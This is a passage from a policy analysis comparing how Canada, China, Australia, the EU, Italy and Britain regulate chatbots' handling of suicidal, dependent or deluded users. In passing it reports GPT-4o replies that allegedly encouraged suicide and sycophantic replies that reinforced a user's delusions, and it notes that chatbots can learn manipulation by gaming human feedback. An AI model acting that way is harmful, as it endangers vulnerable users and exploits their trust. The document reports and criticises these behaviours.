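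But clinicians usually want someone to stay and ask questions. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide. *DistressBench* uses criteria written by clinicians who wanted chatbots to calm the crisis as well as refer the user, which a chatbot can't do once it has stopped replying. Some users may also have nobody else to turn to at the time.

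Whether a chatbot should end a conversation with someone in crisis depends partly on how well it handles such conversations. If the allegations in the Raine case are true, silence would have been far better than GPT-4o's replies. For a model that handles most of these conversations well, ending them probably does more harm than good. The median model in *DistressBench* met fewer than half of the criteria for calming a crisis, so it is hard to say which is better for many products.

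A pause would be better than a hard stop. The chatbot could drop the previous topic, offer a live counsellor, ask what makes it hard to contact one, and then keep talking with the user until a counsellor answers. The bill's wording seems to allow this, and the Commission could write it into regulations. The Commission should also require a trial in which large companies randomly assign users to different kinds of pause and count how many reach a counsellor.

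Bill C-34 would make some of this research easier. Companies would have to submit digital safety plans that assess how well their crisis measures work and explain how they judged this. That is more useful than what California will collect, which is only a count of referrals. The Commission could also order companies to give data to approved researchers. But this data would exclude what users and chatbots wrote to each other, so researchers might learn how many people clicked on a helpline but not why the others didn't.

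The helplines would need to handle the extra demand. If 10 million Canadians used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI's estimates imply that about 15,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a tenth of them contacted 9-8-8, it would receive 1,500 more contacts a week, not counting false alarms. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that regulation should come with more mental health services. howardalaw notes that the provinces are mostly responsible for those services.

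### What the bill does about the police

The bill mainly requires each company to describe in its safety plan the criteria it uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It does not expressly require companies to report dangerous users to the police. The text says criteria "if any", so a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it has none.

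The plan must also give the number of notifications and name the police forces that received them. The public version must leave out the circumstances of each case, and anything else about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. OpenAI has published a total for one quarter of 2026 but not its criteria, so the bill would make it reveal more than it has.

The Commission would have to consult the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the federal privacy commissioner, then issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines would cover cases where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, even if the risk isn't imminent. Jesse Van Rootselaar's account would probably have met that test in June 2025, though OpenAI decided that it did not meet the company's own test.

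But these would be guidelines, and the Commission could not penalise a company for ignoring them, as it could for breaking the act, a regulation or an order. Social media companies would have to keep violent content for a year after removing it, in case the police need it, but the part of the bill on chatbots has no matching rule.

The Commission might try to require companies to call the police by using its power to make regulations on how chatbot companies "address situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. A company would have a strong argument against this, because Parliament dealt with police notification separately, through guidelines, and told the minister to consider later whether to make it compulsory. A court would probably expect Parliament to create such an intrusive duty explicitly.

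That later review must start within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and the minister has a year after the review ends to report to Parliament. If the section took effect in mid-2027, a recommendation on compulsory reporting might not arrive until 2031.

Canada already requires internet companies to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used their service for a child sexual abuse image offence. Supporters of compulsory reporting can cite this duty as a precedent, but an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent message may be fiction, anger or an unwanted thought. A broad duty to report violent messages could overwhelm the police with reports about harmless people.

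Parliament could instead require a report only when trained staff had read a conversation and concluded that the user posed a serious risk. That would cover the decision OpenAI made about Van Rootselaar without making companies report everything their software flags. The review could then examine how well the duty had worked, rather than whether to create one. The Commission would also need to set a minimum standard for how staff review conversations.

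### Penalties and the Criminal Code

The Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of C$30 billion, the maximum would be C$900 million. Each day a violation continued would count as a new violation. A company that misled the Commission or defied one of its orders could be prosecuted and fined up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue, whichever is greater.

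These sums are far larger than the penalties in the US state laws. The bill includes no private right of action, so a bereaved family could complain to the Commission but not sue under the act. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, still expects the new duties to make it easier to argue cases against AI companies in court, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

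British Columbia wants the federal government to go further. In September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and applies to technology companies as it does to others, and pointed to Bill C-34. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address the issue in its current session, but it was unclear whether he meant the bill or something new.

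Diab thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 give prosecutors enough. Sharma's concern has some basis. It is already a crime to counsel someone to kill themselves or commit a murder, but prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. A chatbot has no intention in law, and no employee chose its words. A new offence could avoid this problem by punishing executives who ignored a known danger, but legislators would have to specify how much the executives needed to know. Fines from a regulator don't require proof of anyone's intention, so they are a more practical way to punish a badly designed crisis protocol. The Criminal Code is better suited to cases where managers knew about a specific threat and hid it.

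### How much the bill leaves for later

Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that much of the bill deserves support, including the duty to act responsibly. He objects mainly to the ban on social media accounts and to how much the bill leaves undecided. By his count, it postpones 50 key decisions, leaving 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission. For chatbots, these include the number of users at which the duties apply, the protections for children and any further crisis measures. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* likewise concludes that the exact scope will not be known until draft regulations appear.

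In the House of Commons debates, one MP defended this approach by claiming that a bill that settled every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, calls that implausible. Leaving technical details to a regulator is reasonable when the products change every few months, since a banner specified in a 2026 statute might be outdated by 2028. But Parliament could set the user threshold and define "interrupt" now, because neither depends on the technology.

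Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that the government expected the new regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to get started and make rules. If the bill became law in mid-2027, detailed rules might not arrive before the second half of 2028. The cabinet chooses when each part of the bill takes effect, so it could start the crisis duty sooner, but nobody would enforce it until the regulator existed.

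The Commission's independence is also in dispute. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that the digital rights group OpenMedia urged the committee to strengthen it. The cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five members and could remove them for cause.

Civil liberties groups expect companies to censor too much. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) argues that vague chatbot duties will encourage this. Neilson warns in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that Canadians would have to assume that companies or the police were monitoring their AI conversations. OpenAI already scans chats and reports some users without any such law, but the bill would give other companies a reason to do the same.

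The government responds that the bill protects expression. Miller told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments but thought the existing safeguards were adequate (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). The government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that no regulated service would have to limit users' expression unreasonably.

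The bill's text doesn't fully support that assurance. It includes such a limit for age checks and for social media companies' measures against harmful content, but not for any of the three chatbot duties. It also lists factors for the Commission to use in judging whether a social media company's measures are adequate, such as how effective they are and what the company can afford, but has no such list for chatbots. The Commission would have to consider freedom of expression when it wrote regulations, but that would be little help to a company deciding whether to interrupt a novelist. The committee could fix much of this by copying both provisions from the social media part of the bill into the chatbot part.

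## Rules in China, Australia and Europe

Canada's bill would require a chatbot to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. China's Interim Measures on AI services that imitate people, which took effect on 15 July 2026, also require the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Australia, the European Union and Britain have no equivalent requirement, and their rules mostly limit what a chatbot may produce or who may use it.

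### Which services China regulates

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025. It issued the final version on 10 April 2026 with four other government bodies, including the ministry that runs the police. The official aim is to curb emotional dependence on such chatbots. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI.

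In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) write that China had not had a highly publicised death like those in the United States, but that its policy experts often discussed the Character.AI case. Singer and Sheehan see the rules as an extension of China's long campaign against video game and internet addiction.

The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction". They exempt customer service, work, education and research tools that don't involve such interaction. The measures probably don't apply to companies based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

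It is hard to say when an interaction with a general-purpose chatbot counts as emotional. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards, proposed a test while the rules were still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan explain it, an interaction would qualify if it met at least two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style.

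Under Hong's test, an assistant would become a regulated service once it detected a user's despair and softened its reply. The crisis duty would then apply when the user needed it, but companies would also have a reason not to detect emotions at all.

### What a Chinese company has to do

*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out the duties. A company must first register users with details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. It must then identify users who are in danger. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help.

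If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if a user faces a major financial loss. The duty concerns dangers to the user, so a threat to kill somebody else doesn't clearly trigger it, and the measures don't expressly require the company to call the police.

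The text doesn't specify what the company should tell the contact, or whether a person must check the case first. A company could therefore message a user's mother because a classifier wrongly flagged them. OpenAI's trusted contact feature uses human review to guard against this, and contacts must accept the role in advance. Adults in China can presumably choose whom to name, but that person may not know they were named until the company messages them.

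Companies must also tell users that they are talking to AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who seems dependent. They must remind every user about the time after two hours of continuous use. Users must be able to leave as soon as they ask, even by typing a keyword, and the chatbot may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

The measures ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide. They also ban pandering to users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. The second ban comes close to outlawing sycophancy, but none of the bans mentions delusions. GPT-4o's replies to Michael Lines might break the rule on pandering, though a regulator would have to show that they damaged his relationships, not just his grip on reality.

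Companies must file a security assessment with the provincial internet regulator when they launch a companion service, change it substantially, or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the company recognises and helps users in extreme situations. Officials review the assessments every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that a company has completed its assessment before they list the service.

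This is more demanding than California's count of referrals. But the measures don't require anyone to publish the assessments, so parents and researchers may never learn how many suicidal users a company missed.

Fines for serious violations are capped at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. These amounts are negligible for a company the size of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and China's most popular chatbot. The regulator can also suspend a service, which is a much stronger threat.

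### What changed after the draft

The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) was stricter in several ways.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User who speaks of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes as necessary and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
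| Contact details at registration | Compulsory for minors and older people | Part of registration for users of any age |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Virtual relatives for older people | Banned | Allowed |
| Training models on users' chats | Needs the user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
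| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* describes removing the human takeover as part of a more pragmatic approach. According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly appeared in a conversation the user thought was private.

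Takeovers would also have been expensive. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each needed one 30-minute conversation with a staff member, the company would need about 1,900 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. An app with 100,000 users would have only 150 such conversations a week but would still need at least five people to keep one on duty day and night.

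Dropping the compulsory takeover was reasonable, because nobody had shown that it helps. But the draft also required the chatbot to tell high-risk users how to get professional help, while the final text requires only "corresponding" assistance. A company might satisfy the rule with a soothing message and a text to a relative. China should restore the professional referral, which costs little and is better supported by evidence than calling someone's family.

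Another change, which received less attention, removed what could have become a broad duty to inform on users. Under the draft, companies that found a "major safety hazard" with a user were to restrict the account and report to the authorities. The corresponding article in the final text concerns hazards in the service itself and doesn't mention reporting.

### Companies shut the companions down

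Many companies complied by removing the regulated feature. On 3 July ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao that they would lose their customised characters on 15 July. It cited "product function adjustments", according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Alibaba closed similar features on its chatbot Qwen, and users lost access to their old conversations. Tencent had already removed its companion service from Yuanbao on 30 June.

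Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Other companion apps gained many users from Doubao and Qwen, and began checking identity documents. Some of the demand therefore moved to services that specialise in emotional relationships. Those services have to follow the measures, but they may have less money and fewer staff to handle crises than ByteDance or Alibaba.

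The shutdowns may also have reduced the number of chatbots that the crisis duty covers. People can still tell Doubao that they want to die, but ByteDance can argue that an assistant without companion characters doesn't offer sustained emotional interaction. If regulators accept that argument, China's strictest protections won't cover some of its most widely used chatbots.

Some users took the loss badly. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) features a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that users were still describing an "emotional void" in September. These accounts don't show how common serious distress was. ByteDance gave users even less notice than OpenAI did before retiring GPT-4o. The measures require advance notice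 of a shutdown but set no minimum period, and a month or two would be sensible.

Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from chatbots. Some companies warned that rigid rules would hinder innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

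The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) call for more precise rules in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They criticise the measures' definitions and the unclear division of duties between companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly. The measures single out minors and older people for special protection, and the scholars would also take a user's mental condition into account. This fits the delusion cases, where most of the users were adults under 60. But a company would have to find out which users have a mental illness to give them extra protection, and many users would reasonably object.

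### Australia's age checks

Since 9 March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required companies to stop their companion chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit material, graphic violence or material promoting suicide or self-harm. Companies whose chatbots can produce such material generally have to check users' ages. Industry associations drafted the codes, and the regulator, eSafety, registered the ones that cover companion chatbots in September 2025. A company that breaks a code can be fined up to A$49.5 million, more than a thousand times China's highest fine.

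eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, justified the codes partly with reports from schools that children of 10 and 11 were spending five or six hours a day with AI companions. Those reports are anecdotes. eSafety's own later survey found that few children had ever used a companion, so such heavy use is probably rare.

The regulator can also demand information. In October 2025 it sent notices with detailed questions to Character.AI and three other companion services, which faced fines of up to A$825,000 a day if they did not answer. The notices got results within months, before the codes took effect. The replies exposed serious gaps in protection, and Chub AI then withdrew from Australia.

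The codes restrict types of material, so they are poorly suited to preventing harm that comes from a relationship with a chatbot. A chatbot could persuade a lonely 15-year-old to stop seeing friends without producing anything on the restricted list. The codes also do little to protect adults, who can get the restricted material once they have proved their age. China's regulator, by contrast, treats dependence on a chatbot as the problem, whatever the user's age.

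### What EU law reaches

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

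The European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its maker intending it, for example by gaming the human feedback used in training. Sycophancy arises in a similar way. This weakens any argument a company could make that it never meant its chatbot to manipulate anyone. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot materially impaired the user's ability to decide and that significant harm was at least likely to follow. In a case like Lines's, where the illness came first, this would be as difficult as proving causation in an American court.

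The act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but it doesn't require companies to respond in any particular way when a user mentions suicide.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can designate search engines and platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those services must assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. That October, the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

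The law was designed for services that store or find other people's content, but a conversation about suicide may involve no search at all. If a designation covered only ChatGPT's search results, the duties would not apply to most of the conversations in the lawsuits.

### Italy's action against Replika

Italy used privacy law against the companion chatbot Replika. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people and the lack of a real age check. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, explaining its practices poorly and failing to verify ages.

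Privacy law let Italy act within days, without having to prove that Replika had injured anyone. But privacy law addresses the harm only indirectly. A company could get valid consent, write a clear privacy notice, check every user's age and still run a chatbot that encourages delusions.

Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in the same month as Italy's order. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that many users reacted as though they had lost a partner. China's regulators could have learned from this that people would need help when their companions disappeared.

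### Britain's gap for private chatbots

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for search engines and services where people see one another's posts. It covers a chatbot if users can share its output with others on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, has confirmed that the act does not cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time and have none of these features.

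In February 2026 the British government announced plans to use its Crime and Policing Bill to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales, and encouraging serious self-harm is a crime across the United Kingdom, so the change appears to cover the worst replies alleged in the Raine case.

But those crimes depend on intention. Under the act, a bot's text is judged by what the person who controls the bot can be assumed to have intended. OpenAI plainly doesn't intend its users to die, so it could argue that even a reply encouraging suicide isn't illegal content. Parliament could fix this by having a chatbot's reply judged as if a person had knowingly written it. Telling a man that he is Jesus isn't a crime, though, so the change wouldn't cover most replies that reinforce delusions.

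### Who has to act in a crisis

| Place | What the law requires when a user speaks of suicide | Whom the company must tell |
|---|---|---|
| China | The company intervenes with suitable help | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Australia | The chatbot keeps material promoting suicide from minors | Nobody |
| European Union | No specific response | Nobody |
| Britain | No specific response; the planned change concerns illegal content | Nobody |
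| Canada (bill) | The chatbot interrupts and refers the user to a crisis service | Nobody |

No country in the table requires a company employee to speak to the user, now that China has dropped its rule that an employee take over the conversation. None requires a call to the police or an ambulance. China relies on the user's family, while in the other countries the response depends mainly on the model and anything the company chooses to add.

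Relatives can go to the person's home, remove dangerous objects and stay overnight, which neither a chatbot nor a hotline can do. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University quoted by Xinhua, thinks that alerting contacts in serious cases will protect users better as more services adopt it. But some people are suicidal because of their families, and the survey of therapy clients suggests that others will say less if they know a message may go to their parents.

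The surveillance is also more worrying in China than elsewhere. To find users in crisis, a company has to scan intimate conversations, link them to registered people and keep logs. The same measures ban content that opposes "core socialist values" or incites subversion. The safeguards against misuse are a general duty to protect privacy and limits on sharing data, but those limits don't apply when another law requires the data to be shared. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are depressed about politics has reason to fear what the company detects and who else may read the conversation.

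A better version of the Chinese rule would let adults decide whether to name a contact, require that person's consent, and have a trained reviewer read the conversation before anyone sends an alert. It would also require companies to delete flagged conversations once the danger had passed. Some isolated users would name nobody, so the chatbot would still need to offer a crisis service.

### No evidence of effect yet

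There appear to be no published data on whether any of these rules has reduced suicides, psychotic episodes or dependence. China's measures are less than five months old, and Australia's codes on companion chatbots are less than nine months old. Before China's measures took effect, Singer and Sheehan noted that neither China's approach nor California's had been tested at scale. The removal of companions from Doubao and Qwen shows that the rules changed products, but the people who used those companions may be better off, worse off or using another app.

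The closest evidence comes from China's limits on video games. In 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of playing time and found no credible sign that heavy play became less common after the restriction. Their data didn't separate minors from adults, so they could have missed an effect on minors. Still, if a mandatory limit had no detectable effect in so much data, there is little reason to expect much from a reminder that users can dismiss.

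China could find out more easily than any other country whether alerting users' contacts helps them, because its companies already have to report on how they handle users in extreme situations. The regulator could require those reports to include how many contacts companies alerted, how many of those alerts were mistaken, and how many users got help within a day, and then publish the totals.
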